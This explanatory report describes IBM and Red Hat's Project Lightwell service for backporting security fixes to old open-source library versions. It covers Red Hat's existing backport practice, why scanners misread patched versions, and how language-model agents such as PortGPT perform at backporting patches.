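# How Project Lightwell's AI clearinghouse finds, validates and backports open-source patches

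## What Lightwell does and why companies do not simply upgrade

Lightwell is a subscription service from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat that supplies security fixes for the exact versions of open-source libraries that companies already run. The two firms put it on sale in July 2026, drawing on the $5 billion they had pledged to open-source security in May. IBM (2026) names Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat as its general manager. AI models and human engineers find the flaws, write the fixes and check them. Red Hat's *Lightwell* page lists two annual subscriptions. Lightwell Network gives customers access to private repositories of ready-built libraries, for Java and Python at launch, from which their build tools download corrected versions. Lightwell Clearinghouse also lets customers report a flaw and request a fix for the version they run, under an embargo if necessary. During an embargo, those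 who know of a vulnerability and its fix keep both from the public for an agreed period. Under Red Hat's *Scope of Coverage*, the Network subscription covers only security flaws, Red Hat decides which of them to fix, and customers apply the patches without Red Hat's help.

The libraries come with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and a provenance attestation, which is a signed record that ties a package to its source code and to the system that built it. Lightwell invented neither, and InfoQ (2026) describes the service as a package of existing security ideas. Red Hat and IBM are mainly selling companies a way to avoid upgrading.

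### One flaw in a small application

Suppose an insurer has a small Java application in which clerks read and approve claims. For logging in, its developers use a library that another team at the company maintains, and they name that library in the application's build file. It is a direct dependency. The login library relies on Spring Security, a popular package for controlling who may do what, and Spring Security relies on spring-core, the base library of the Spring Framework. The insurer's developers never asked for spring-core. Maven, the main build tool for Java, reads each library's own list of requirements and includes those libraries automatically, as Apache Maven's *Introduction to the Dependency Mechanism* explains. That makes spring-core a transitive dependency:

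`claims application → login library → Spring Security → spring-core 5.3.17`

Most dependencies are transitive, meaning that other dependencies bring them in. Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye (2025), in *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven*, counted about 236 million dependency links in a May 2023 snapshot of the Maven ecosystem, and only 19.5% of them were direct. According to Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dependency Risks*, vulnerabilities reach 31% of the latest Maven releases through direct dependencies and 63% through transitive ones.

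Version 5.3.17 is pinned, meaning that the application keeps using it while newer releases come out. Maven pins versions by default, while npm, the equivalent tool for JavaScript, accepts newer compatible releases automatically by default. Vikram and colleagues trace the difference to the many Java libraries whose supposedly compatible releases have broken the programs that use them. Pinning protects against that and lets a developer rebuild the same program later from the same parts, but it also preserves every flaw in those parts. The study found that over 60% of the projects using popular Maven libraries had at least one stale pin, meaning that the project was released with an old version of a library when a newer one with the same major number was already out.

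In September 2025 the Spring project published CVE-2025-41249. (A CVE is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.) A developer using Spring can mark a method so that, for instance, only managers may call it. If the mark is in a certain kind of generic parent class, Spring may fail to find it, and the permission check can go wrong. GitLab's *CVE-2025-41249* (2025) entry places the flaw in spring-core. Spring's *CVE-2025-41249* (2025) notice lists versions 5.3.0 to 5.3.44 as affected. That range includes the insurer's copy, which is three steps down a dependency tree that its developers may never have looked at.

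### Why the upgrade stalls

Spring is the upstream project here, meaning it writes and publishes the software. The insurer and anyone else who packages or uses the software are downstream. Spring released the fix for free in version 6.2.11. It also fixed the 5.3 line in version 5.3.45, but sold that version only to commercial customers because free support for 5.3 had ended on 31 August 2024 (Hoeller, 2024, *Support timeline announcement for Spring Framework 6.0.x and 5.3.x*). Spring (2025) suggested that everyone else consider upgrading to a supported free version.

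Upgrading from Spring 5.3 to 6.2 is a big change. Spring 5.3 runs on Java 8 and on Java EE 8, a set of standard interfaces for business software. Spring 6 needs at least Java 17 and Jakarta EE 9, according to Spring's version notes. Jakarta EE 9 renamed the standard packages, so code that uses the old names no longer compiles. The insurer's developers can edit their own code but not the login library, which belongs to another team that has to move to a newer Spring Security before anyone else can finish.

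Maven lets developers replace spring-core alone by declaring the newer version as a direct dependency, which overrides the version that Spring Security specifies. But Spring Security then runs on a library whose interfaces differ from those it was written for. *Minimizing Breaking Changes and Redundancy in Mitigating Technical Lag for Java Projects* (2025) found that, in real applications, changed interfaces in transitive dependencies can also cause problems in the application itself. Excluding the library is worse if something still needs it, and the literature review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) rates exclusion as high-risk.

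Once the program compiles, somebody has to check that it still works. Regression testing means rerunning the old tests to find regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. When Vikram and colleagues borrowed test suites from other projects that used the same library, one to five borrowed suites covered 35 to 100% more of the library's code than a single project's own tests did. So a clean run of the insurer's tests would be weaker evidence than it looks.

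Red Hat also lists certification and release windows as obstacles to upgrading. Some systems are allowed to run only in a version that an auditor or a customer has approved, and some businesses change live systems only on set dates. Andrew Brown, Red Hat's chief revenue officer, calls the upgrade path "frequently impossible" in highly regulated settings. Black Duck's *2026 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2026) makes the milder claim that testing, documentation and approval slow every change in regulated industries. Both companies sell remedies for the problem, and neither gives a figure for how often certification blocks an upgrade. Release windows cannot be the only obstacle, since 60% of the organisations in a Black Duck survey put new code into production daily or more often. Black Duck says the same organisations take months or years to update their components. In its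 audits, only 7% of components were at the latest version, and 41% were ten or more versions behind.

The version that gets free fixes also keeps changing. Minella (2025) wrote in *Updates to Spring Support Policy* that each Spring release gets one year of free support, and conceded that "Upgrading is hard." In June 2026, Spring was still publishing free fixes for the 6.2 line (Spring, 2026). That August, it released a free fix for a cross-site scripting flaw only in version 7.0.9 and reserved the fixes for all older lines for paying customers (Spring, 2026). An insurer that had upgraded to 6.2 to get the September 2025 fix would have had eleven months before it needed to pay or upgrade again to get a fix.

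Upgrading can still be worthwhile, and Vikram and colleagues argue for more of it. In their data, 10% of the available upgrades would have removed known vulnerabilities and 3% would have introduced new ones. But they counted only upgrades within the same major version, where the risk of breakage is lowest, so their figures don't cover the jump from 5 to 6.

### The other choices, and what they cost

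Brian Gracely, who directs portfolio strategy at Red Hat, described to Cyber Magazine (2026) a company's three options for dealing with a flaw. It can force the upgrade, which removes the flaw but often breaks things and leads to a round of testing. It can write its own patch, or it can do nothing and "hope hackers don't exploit it". Brown lists the same options and calls them "equally painful". That seems too simple, because they cause problems at different times and for different people.

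Writing one's own patch is legal and, for a single flaw, often feasible, since the source code of both the old version and the fix may be public. The insurer's developers would copy the relevant change from 6.2.11 into 5.3.17, adapt it, and build a private spring-core. But Gracely warns that this "leaves you responsible for maintaining that custom fix forever". Spring's changelog for the commercial 5.3 line lists fixes for seventeen CVEs in a single release, 5.3.49. A team that patches its own copy has to read all seventeen, decide which ones matter and patch those too, and this is only one library.

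Accepting the risk of not patching takes no immediate work, and sometimes it is the right decision. *Patching is Hard and Risky* (2017), a post on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, weighs the risk that a patch does damage against the risk that someone uses the flaw. It concludes that companies should patch at once, even without the normal tests, if attackers are already using the flaw. Equifax, the credit bureau usually cited as a warning, left an available patch for the Apache Struts library unapplied for more than two months, and in 2017 attackers took sensitive data on over 140 million people.

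Regulation is adding to the pressure on companies to patch sooner. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, companies that sell software products in Europe have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first notice due within 24 hours. The rest of the act applies from December 2027. An insurer's internal application probably doesn't count as such a product, but financial firms are covered by a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Black Duck interprets that law as pushing them to know their software suppliers in detail and to limit the risk from unpatched flaws.

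The remaining option is a backport, a fix written for a newer version and adapted to an older one. Red Hat has long backported fixes for its own Linux products, and Gracely presents backporting as the way out of the three bad choices. His list omits the backports that were already on the market, such as Spring's commercial 5.3.45 and OpenLogic's patched builds of Spring versions whose free support has ended. With those vendors, a company has to find a supplier for each ageing library, if one exists. Patches for legacy versions are often not immediately available, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted when IBM announced the project.

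Lightwell covers more libraries than Spring's paid support (IBM put the launch catalogue at more than 6,500 packages) and changes less in each. Spring's paid fix would take the insurer from 5.3.17 to 5.3.45, including every other change made over those 28 releases. Red Hat instead patches 5.3.17 directly. Under the numbering scheme in Red Hat's *Get started* (2026) guide, 5.3.17.rhlw-00001 means upstream version 5.3.17 with only a first set of security patches added.

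The insurer would pay a yearly fee and would still have to test the patched library and put it into production. It would also depend on Red Hat's judgment about which flaws are worth fixing. The subscription excludes ordinary bugs, so those in 5.3.17 would remain, and each year on the old version would make the eventual upgrade longer. A backport lets a company delay upgrading, which may be exactly what it needs if its system is certified, but it is arguably a poor choice for a company that could have upgraded in an afternoon.

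### How many vulnerabilities, and how many that matter

IBM's case for Lightwell relies on one statistic. IBM's *Lightwell* (2026) product page states that "audited codebases contain 581 vulnerabilities on average", and IBM (2026) used the figure again at the July launch. It comes from Black Duck, which audited 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025 for mergers, regulatory compliance and internal risk reviews. The mean number of open-source vulnerabilities per codebase had more than doubled from 280 the year before.

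The median rose too, but only from 59 to 78. Half of the codebases had 78 vulnerabilities or fewer, and a small group with enormous counts pulled the mean far above that. The worst had 38,998, which alone adds about 41 to the mean across 947 codebases. The typical codebase in this sample had roughly an eighth of the 581 vulnerabilities that Cyber Magazine describes as "lurking in the average enterprise codebase", a phrase that will make readers picture a typical company.

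The mean of 581 also includes repeats. If the same vulnerable library appears in ten places in a codebase, Black Duck counts it ten times; counting each distinct flaw once lowers the mean to 237. Some of the growth reflects a change in record-keeping. In 2024 the Linux kernel team began to assign its own CVE numbers, and kernel CVEs rose from 290 in 2023 to over 3,500, which added hundreds of vulnerabilities to some codebases whose code had not changed. In the year the mean doubled, the share of codebases with at least one high-risk vulnerability fell from 81% to 78%, and the share with a critical one fell from 48% to 44%. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* quotes Tim Mackey of Black Duck, who takes the decline as a sign that teams are dealing with the worst problems first.

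There is a bigger gap between having a vulnerability and being open to attack through it. Spring's notice for CVE-2025-41249 exempts any application that does not enable Spring Security's method-level checks, or that has no security annotations on methods in generic parent classes. The scanning rule in Tenable's *Spring Framework 5.3.x &lt; 5.3.45 / 6.1.x &lt; 6.1.23* entry goes by the version number, so the insurer's claims application and a neighbouring program that uses spring-core for something harmless would get the same finding. Other flaws can be exploited only under even narrower conditions. For one from April 2026, Spring (2026) lists four conditions that must all hold, including that the application's cache is empty when the attacker gets access.

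Sometimes the program does not need the vulnerable library at all. *Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (2025) cites an earlier study of 9,639 Java programs in which 57% of transitive dependencies were unnecessary, compared with 2% of direct ones. An attacker usually cannot exploit a flaw in code that never runs, though the flaw still adds to the program's vulnerability count.

VEX, short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, is a machine-readable format for recording such distinctions by listing whether a given vulnerability affects a given product. Red Hat publishes a VEX file for every CVE in its own database, but those files describe Red Hat's products. The insurer's developers have to check for themselves whether the claims application has security marks in a generic parent class.

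## Before 2026: how Red Hat backports fixes for RHEL and OpenShift

Red Hat had been backporting security fixes, mainly for its own products, for more than twenty years when it announced Lightwell. Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) is an operating system for company servers, and OpenShift is a platform that runs applications in containers across many machines. Both consist largely of packages, which are bundles of program files that Red Hat builds from upstream code. For each major release of RHEL, Red Hat picks an upstream version of a package, usually keeps that version for as long as it supports the release, and backports security fixes to it.

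Red Hat's *Backporting Security Fixes* uses PHP, a programming language for websites, as its example. RHEL 6 came with PHP 5.3, which the PHP project stopped supporting on 14 August 2014. Two months later, a flaw became known that let a remote attacker crash a PHP application and possibly run code on the server. The project fixed it in version 5.4 but not in 5.3. Since moving to 5.4 could have broken customers' applications, Red Hat put the fix into 5.3. The insurer with the old Spring library is in much the same position, but its copy of Spring did not come from Red Hat.

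Even a small upgrade can break compatibility with existing software. Red Hat Linux 8.0, a predecessor of RHEL, included version 2.0.40 of the Apache web server. Apache fixed several security flaws in 2.0.43, but by then it had also changed the interface that connects add-on modules to the server. Red Hat explains that upgrading would have forced administrators to recompile their modules or get new copies of third-party modules from their suppliers.

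To avoid this, Red Hat's engineers isolate the security fix from the other upstream changes, check it for unwanted side effects and apply it to the version already in use. According to Red Hat's *An Open Approach to Vulnerability Management* (2024), this keeps programs that depend on the package working and helps customers avoid the new bugs and vulnerabilities that arrive with new features. Red Hat calls the second benefit "proven" but doesn't cite a study.

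Despite the freeze, Red Hat sometimes replaces a package with a newer upstream version, which it calls rebasing, if backporting is impractical or if few other programs depend on the package. Web browsers are a typical case. Red Hat also backports new features, notably into the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a RHEL kernel with an old version number can contain a lot of newer code.

### How long Red Hat maintains a version

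Red Hat supports RHEL 8, 9 and 10 for ten years each. Minor releases such as 9.4 can add features during the first five years, after which customers get fixes but no new features. Throughout, Red Hat makes "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that programs built for one minor release still run on the next, though it may make exceptions for critical security problems. Customers can also pay to stay on certain minor releases for six years, and to extend support for the last minor release of each major version to year fourteen or beyond. These extensions add work because one flaw may need a separate backport for each minor release that Red Hat still supports.

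OpenShift changes faster than RHEL. Red Hat supported each minor release of OpenShift 4 for 18 months, with extensions to as much as 36 months for even-numbered releases. From OpenShift 5 onwards, it supports every minor release for 24 months and sells extensions to 60 months for one release a year. During normal support, customers can put off moving to the next minor version, such as from 5.2 to 5.3, but they have to install the latest patch release of their current one to get security fixes.

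### From a report to an advisory

When someone reports a vulnerability, Red Hat's security response team first checks which of the company's products it may affect. The team assigns a CVE number, sets an initial severity rating and files a ticket with the engineers responsible. It publishes its assessment straight away unless the flaw is under embargo. Under Red Hat's *Security Update Policy*, the company does not confirm that an embargoed flaw exists until it becomes public.

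A flaw's severity rating affects whether and how soon Red Hat fixes it. Red Hat's *Severity ratings* defines four levels, and Red Hat has published a real example of each.

| Rating | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A remote attacker can easily take over the system without logging in and without any action by a user. | Log4Shell: sending a specially written web address to a vulnerable server could give an attacker access. |
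| Important | An attacker can easily compromise data or disrupt a service. For instance, a local user gains extra privileges, or a remote attacker shuts the service down. | Looney Tunables: a flaw in a basic Linux library lets a local user gain full control. |
| Moderate | The flaw could do similar damage but is harder to exploit, or matters only in an unlikely configuration. | A flaw in the monitoring tool Grafana lets an attacker bypass a login method that Red Hat's products do not support. |
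| Low | Exploitation needs unlikely circumstances or does minimal harm. | The text editor vim crashes under a particular combination of settings. |

The Grafana flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard scale, but Red Hat could rate it Moderate because it knows how its own products are set up. Libraries are harder to rate because Red Hat says it cannot always know how other companies' applications use them, so it considers the applications it ships and other popular software. Lightwell's customers need fixes for libraries inside applications Red Hat has never seen.

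Red Hat generally fixes Critical and Important flaws in every version it supports. Its 2024 policy did not guarantee fixes for Moderate and Low flaws, partly because a fix can introduce more risk than a minor flaw poses. Since April 2025, the standard criteria for RHEL updates have also included Moderate flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or higher.

Red Hat does not raise a flaw's rating just because someone publishes an attack, but it does prioritize any flaw that attackers are already using. In 2021, attackers used 26 of the 1,596 vulnerabilities it counted, according to a list kept by the US government's cybersecurity agency. Only eight of the 26 were rated Critical or Important, and the other 18 were rated Moderate or Low. About 1,300 vulnerabilities had those lower ratings, so the chance of attack through any one of them was small. Still, a customer who patched only Critical and Important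 flaws would have missed most of the ones that attackers used that year.

Once an engineer has adapted the fix, Red Hat rebuilds the package and signs it with a cryptographic key. The signature lets customers check that the package came from Red Hat and that nobody has altered it. In 2025, Red Hat upgraded its signing system to add a second signature, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *Backporting Security Fixes* says Red Hat checks for side effects but does not describe the tests. Red Hat also has a "strict no-regression policy", which requires a fix in an older release to go into all later ones but does not cover testing. Finally, Red Hat publishes a security advisory that lists the vulnerabilities, the overall severity and the new packages.

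### Reading the version number of OpenSSH

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. On 1 July 2024 its developers disclosed CVE-2024-6387, a flaw in versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1, and released version 9.8 to fix it. An attacker who repeatedly connected and failed to log in within the time limit might be able to run code with full control of the server. In the lab, this took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-6387* page rates the flaw Important because an attack requires significant resources.

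RHEL 9 uses OpenSSH 8.7p1, which is in the affected range. Red Hat did not move its customers to 9.8. On 3 July, Red Hat's *RHSA-2024:4312* (2024) advisory announced this package instead:

`openssh-8.7p1-38.el9_4.1`

The upstream version is still 8.7p1. The rest is Red Hat's release number, where 38 is Red Hat's revision number for the package, `el9_4` means RHEL 9.4, and the last digit marks an update within 9.4. The unfixed package was `openssh-8.7p1-38.el9`, so here the fix changed only the last few characters.

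Red Hat issued separate packages for customers on older minor releases, in *RHSA-2024:4340* (2024) for RHEL 9.2 and *RHSA-2024:4389* (2024) for RHEL 9.0. It updated RHEL 9.4 again for a second flaw, CVE-2024-6409, in *RHSA-2024:4457* (2024). *RHBA-2024:9365* (2024), for RHEL 9.5, still listed OpenSSH 8.7p1 but added fixes for two ordinary bugs.

| Package | RHEL release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
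| `openssh-8.7p1-38.el9` | 9.4 | Vulnerable to CVE-2024-6387 |
| `openssh-8.7p1-38.el9_4.1` | 9.4 | CVE-2024-6387 fixed |
| `openssh-8.7p1-30.el9_2.4` | 9.2 | CVE-2024-6387 fixed |
| `openssh-8.7p1-12.el9_0.1` | 9.0 | CVE-2024-6387 fixed |
| `openssh-8.7p1-38.el9_4.4` | 9.4 | CVE-2024-6409 fixed |
| `openssh-8.7p1-43.el9` | 9.5 | Two ordinary bugs fixed |

Red Hat was partly responsible for CVE-2024-6409, a flaw in OpenSSH. Benatto (2024) noted in Red Hat's bug tracker that it affected only the OpenSSH versions shipped with RHEL 9. The foundation behind Rocky Linux, a free system compatible with RHEL, traced the flaw to an auditing patch that Red Hat had added to OpenSSH (RESF, *CVE-2024-6409*). The patch put extra code into a cleanup function, and that code was unsafe to run when the server interrupted a login that had taken too long. The unmodified upstream version apparently did not have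 the problem. A vendor that maintains its own variant of an old program can therefore introduce flaws that upstream users never face, and it has to find and fix them itself.

### Why a scanner reports a fixed package as vulnerable

After an administrator installs the fixed package, the server still has OpenSSH 8.7p1. Tenable's *OpenSSH &lt; 9.8 RCE* rule flags any version before 9.8 and, according to its entry, relies only on the version number that the program reports. A patched server therefore gets the same warning as an unpatched one. Tenable advises upgrading to 9.8 or later, but RHEL 9.5 did not include that version. An administrator who followed the advice would have to replace Red Hat's package with another build and maintain that build themselves.

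A scanner that also reads Red Hat's release number still has to know which minor release a package belongs to and which exact build contains the fix for that release. Revision 30 for RHEL 9.2 contains the fix, but the original revision 38 for RHEL 9.4 does not, so a scanner that treated the higher number as safer would get both wrong.

Red Hat publishes that information in machine-readable form. It was a founding board member of OVAL, an older format, in 2002, and it added VEX files in October 2023. The VEX files show whether a flaw is fixed, is still open or never applied for each combination of product and component. Red Hat's *Technical Guidance for Vulnerability Scanning Vendors* tells scanner makers to identify each component in a container and the Red Hat product it belongs to, so that they can match it to the right entry.

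Public vulnerability databases also record the backported fix. OSV's *RHSA-2024:4312* (2024) record lists `8.7p1-38.el9_4.1` as the fixed build for RHEL 9. GCVE's *CVE-2024-6387* record lists upstream versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 as affected, but marks the RHEL 9 package as unaffected from that same build onwards. A scanner that uses the RHEL 9 entry will report the patched server as unaffected.

Whether a scanner recognises backported fixes depends on its maker. Red Hat's (2025) certification rules, updated in December 2025, require scanners to use its VEX data, recognise backported fixes and avoid judging a package by its version number alone. Certified scanners must also leave out, or clearly label, any CVE that Red Hat has marked as not affecting the product. Makers must renew the certification every year. But the programme is only for commercial vendors of container scanners that want Red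 Hat's approval, and a company may well use a scanner from outside it.

### What Red Hat had already automated

By late 2024, Red Hat had automated part of its backporting for the Linux kernel. *Backport Automation* describes the system. It comes from CentOS Stream, the public project where Red Hat prepares the next minor release of RHEL. Each automatic backport belongs to one ticket in Jira, Red Hat's issue tracker. After the security team files a ticket for a kernel CVE, a script adds the identifiers of the upstream commits (recorded changes to the code) that fix it. Developers can also enter the identifiers by hand.

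The new entry alerts the backporting tool, which goes ahead only under these conditions:

- The ticket's status is New or Planning.
- The ticket names a valid release to fix.
- Red Hat currently allows backports to that release.
- The ticket has no merge request yet, meaning no proposed code change awaiting review.
- The ticket has no label from an earlier automatic attempt.
- At least one of the entries looks like a commit identifier.

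The tool then copies the commits one by one onto the current code of the older release. If that works, it opens a draft merge request. A developer must check the result and, if it is correct, approve it and send it for further review. If the copying fails, the tool labels the ticket as a failure and posts a comment with the next steps. A second script checks a few times a day for fixes that developers have prepared for a newer minor release. Once such a fix is far enough through review, the script tries to copy it into older minor releases.

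This saves work when the old and new code are similar enough for the same change to fit. The tool does not rewrite a fix for code that has changed more, which is the harder part of backporting. The documentation gives no success rate and describes the system's monitoring as still under development.

Red Hat's engineers had also built a service that automatically rebuilds Java libraries from source. It is part of Konflux, an open-source build platform from Red Hat. Developers normally download these libraries as finished files and cannot be sure who built them or how. According to Konflux's *Configuring dependencies rebuild for Java applications*, the service first lists the libraries in an application, then looks for each one's source repository and the tag that marks the right version. It works out how to build the library, trying several versions of the Java development kit if necessary,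 and stores the result. Once all the builds succeed, the developers can rebuild their application entirely from these copies, and its SBOM will show no libraries from third-party repositories.

Old libraries are often hard to rebuild from source. The service may fail to find the repository because the project has moved, or fail to match the version to a tag. Some releases contain no build file. In one such case, engineers made their own copy of the project and wrote the missing file. Someone has to solve these problems before anyone can patch an old library, since a corrected source file is of little use if nobody can build it. But the service itself does not fix vulnerabilities. If it rebuilt the insurer's spring-core 5.3.17 from source, the new copy would have a known origin but still contain the flaw.

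Red Hat also used AI before Lightwell. In 2025 it deployed a model to interpret warnings from tools that scan source code for possible flaws. The model examined each warning alongside the surrounding code, which reduced the number of false alarms engineers had to read.

### The libraries that Red Hat did not cover

In March 2024, Red Hat's security team oversaw more than 400,000 components and versions, and Red Hat had chosen which ones to include. When Red Hat backported a fix to OpenSSH 8.7p1, every customer on the same minor release could install the same package.

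This arrangement did not cover customers' own applications. In its OpenShift policy, Red Hat tells customers to check with the supplier of any third-party software they run on the platform, because that software has its own life cycle. The insurer could have run its claims application on fully patched versions of OpenShift and RHEL and still been using a vulnerable copy of spring-core.

Customers began to press Red Hat on this in 2026, according to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*. Some had access to Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, and wondered how exposed they were to the vulnerabilities it might find. Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, said the company first offered to help with the software it distributes. Customers wanted the same assurance for all the open-source packages they used in production. Julio Guijarro, Red Hat's chief technology officer for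 Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said some customers have "the same library hundreds of times, different versions, different variants". Each version may need its own backport.

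## To 2026: how language models learned to backport patches

Backporting is easier than repairing a flaw from scratch, because a correct fix already exists. It usually takes seven steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the flaw, and separate it from unrelated changes.
2. Check whether the old version has the flaw at all.
3. Find the old code that corresponds to the code the fix changes.
4. Adapt the change to that code.
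5. Add anything the fix relies on that the old version lacks.
6. Compile the result.
7. Test that the flaw is gone and that everything else still works.

If the surrounding code has hardly changed between versions, the standard command `git cherry-pick` can copy the commit to the older one, and Red Hat's kernel tool already handles such cases automatically. Backporting becomes difficult when the two versions have diverged.

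Code often moves or is renamed between versions. CVE-2022-32250 was a memory flaw in the Linux kernel, which developers fixed by moving a check earlier. The patch did not fit Linux 5.4. *PortGPT* (2025), a paper about an AI backporting tool of the same name, describes how an engineer would adapt it. The patch changes two places in the code. In the first, the engineer mainly has to replace the variable name `expr_info` with the older name, `info`. The second is a function that does not exist in 5.4. The engineer finds from the project's history that its code used to be part of another function in a different file, and makes the change there.

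Other fixes rely on code that the old version never had. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) describes a Java fix that only adds a missing call to a function that sets up a security filter. The old version had no such function, so the backport had to add one, adapted to the older code, and call it from an extra place.

Code can also look the same in two versions but behave differently. Suppose a fix limits a copy to 63 characters because the program sets aside room for 64. If the old version sets aside only 32, the same fix still compiles, but the copy can run past the end of that space.

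### Carrying a Spring fix to version 5.3.17

The insurer's version of Spring has another, better-known flaw: CVE-2022-22965, or Spring4Shell. A remote attacker could use it to take control of a system, according to CISA's *Spring Releases Security Updates Addressing "Spring4Shell" and Spring Cloud Function Vulnerabilities* (2022). Spring fixed it in versions 5.3.18 and 5.2.20. The example below illustrates how an engineer could backport the fix to 5.3.17, but it is not a documented Lightwell build.

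Even finding the right commit takes some care. Corgea's *Remote Code Execution in Spring Framework* entry links to the Spring commit that begins `002546b3e4b8`. OSV's *CVE-2022-22965* (2022) record instead lists `707a24c48b21` as the first fixed commit in the 5.3 line. OSV derived that entry from the version number 5.3.18, so the commit probably marks the whole release. A tool that treated it as the patch could copy the wrong change.

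The next step is to check that 5.3.17 is vulnerable. It is the last affected 5.3 release, according to CSA Singapore's *[Update] Zero-Day Vulnerability in Spring Framework* (2022). The alert also covers 5.2 releases up to 5.2.19 and all older versions, but all the affected versions are vulnerable only on Java 9 or later. Spring had patched a related flaw in 2010, and CISA explains that Java 9 opened a way around that patch. The same Spring code is therefore open to the attack on Java 9 but not on Java 8, which an engineer could not tell by comparing two versions of Spring. The known attack also requires the application to be installed in a particular way on the Tomcat web server, though Spring's *CVE-2022-22965* notice warns that there may be other ways to exploit the flaw.

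Sonatype's *CVE-2022-22965* (2022) entry places the vulnerable code in the class `CachedIntrospectionResults`. The source code of an older release on yawk.at describes it as an internal class that stores information about the properties of Java classes. The fix makes Spring stricter about which of those properties it exposes. The class belongs to spring-beans, so that is the library to rebuild. Red Hat's *Bug 2070348 (CVE-2022-22965, MI-2022-002)* (2022) record places the flaw in two other Spring modules, but they inherit it from spring-beans.

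Since 5.3.17 came just before 5.3.18, the change should fit with little or no adaptation. A much older release would probably need more. The engineer then compiles the library and runs the tests. At least one run must use Java 9 or later, because on Java 8 the attack would fail even without the fix.

A vulnerable feature may need more than one backport. Two weeks after the first fix, Spring (2022) disclosed another flaw in the same feature and fixed it in 5.3.19. OSV's entry for that flaw, *CVE-2022-22968* (2022), lists a downstream record labelled RHLW. The record appears to be Lightwell's, so Red Hat may have backported the second fix to at least one version.

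Version 5.3.20 then tightened property filtering again, and a user reported on GitHub that their application could no longer read a database property it needed. An engineer who copied only the two security fixes into 5.3.17 would leave that change out. Red Hat promises on its *Remediated repository version suffixes* page that Lightwell's patches will likewise include only security fixes.

### From fixed rules to language models

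Researchers first automated backporting with fixed rules, mostly for Linux. *Automated Patch Backporting in Linux (Experience Paper)*, which introduced the tool FixMorph in 2021, found that developers backported around 8% of the changes to the main kernel, often more than a month later. FixMorph converts code into a tree of its grammatical parts, so it can match two functions even if the names in them differ. TSBPort, from 2023, also tracks how a program's statements depend on one another, and has templates for common fixes, such as an added safety check. PatchWeave works out what a fix achieves by analysing how the program runs on an input that triggers the flaw, but such inputs are often unavailable. These tools fail on changes their rules do not cover. In the example of the smaller memory space, TSBPort can shorten the copy to fit, but it fails if the old program reserves the space in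 a different way.

Language models don't need such templates, because they have learned from large amounts of code. The tools PPatHF and Mystique use language models to rewrite one function at a time, but a person has to pick the function, and neither tool can look through the project's history or revise a patch that fails. *MigGPT*, a study of Linux patches kept outside the main kernel, found that language models struggled to identify where a change belonged in a new version.

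### How PortGPT works

PortGPT is an agent, meaning that a language model calls tools and chooses its next step from the results. Its developers designed it to follow the steps an engineer would take, and for most of their tests they ran it on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It has five tools:

- **ViewCode** shows any range of lines from any version of the project.
- **LocateSymbol** finds the definition of a function or variable.
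- **GitUtils** lists the commits that changed the relevant lines after the two versions split, and traces code that moved to another place.
- **ApplyHunk** tries to apply a change to the old version and reports any errors.
- **CompileTest** compiles the patched program and reports any errors.

PortGPT splits the original patch into hunks, or blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and adapts each one separately. For CVE-2022-32250, it found the older variable name in the project's history. For the second hunk, it traced the missing function's code to the file that used to contain it.

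If a hunk does not fit, ApplyHunk finds the most similar code in the old version and highlights the differences. The model then tries again. Small copying errors in the surrounding lines are common, so after three failed attempts the tool corrects those lines itself.

PortGPT then combines the hunks and compiles the program. Its first patch for CVE-2023-52752, another kernel flaw, used two fields that the old version did not have, `ses_lock` and `ses_status`. After the compiler reported the error, the model looked up the old definition and found a `status` field, with a comment that named the lock protecting it. It rewrote the patch to use that field and lock.

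### Easy and hard patches

*PortGPT* reports results on 1,961 patches, of which 1,815 were Linux kernel patches from the FixMorph and TSBPort studies. The researchers compared each result with the developers' own backport, and three people reviewed every patch that differed. The table gives the share of correct patches by how much the original fix had to change.

| Tool | Identical (170 patches) | Moved only (1,208) | Renamed (92) | Restructured (345) | All (1,815) |
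|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortGPT | 100% | 98% | 80% | 54% | 89% |
| TSBPort, given the right file | 100% | 99% | 75% | 46% | 88% |
| TSBPort, not given the file | 95% | 76% | 66% | 43% | 71% |
| FixMorph | 12% | 31% | 25% | 9% | 25% |

The 89% is less impressive than it seems because in three quarters of these cases the fix needed no change except perhaps a new location, and TSBPort did almost as well once it had the right file. PortGPT's advantage is that it finds the file itself and handles restructured code better.

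The researchers also collected 146 newer and harder patches from 34 projects in C, C++ and Go, leaving out those that needed no changes. PortGPT backported 62% of them correctly, and 44% of the restructured ones. On the 69 C patches, which the older tools could also attempt, PortGPT succeeded on 61%, compared with 35% for TSBPort and 4% for FixMorph.

PortGPT relied heavily on its tools. Removing the compiler lowered its score on the 146 patches from 62% to 50%. Removing both GitUtils and LocateSymbol lowered it to 45%. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 raised the number of correct patches only from 91 to 92, while Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta that often made faulty tool calls, produced 24. In this test, the model had to be good enough to use the tools, but a stronger one added little. Across the whole dataset, a patch took under three minutes and cost $0.19 on average.

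For a more practical test, the researchers chose 18 security patches that earlier attempts had failed to backport to Linux 6.1 and that nobody had adapted by hand. PortGPT backported nine, and kernel maintainers reviewed and merged them all. Of the other nine, seven failed because the code's structure had changed too much, and two applied without changes but caused regressions. TSBPort backported two of the 18.

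PortGPT also backported 10 of 16 patches to older versions of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution. It succeeded on all six of the simpler patches but only four of the ten that needed restructuring.

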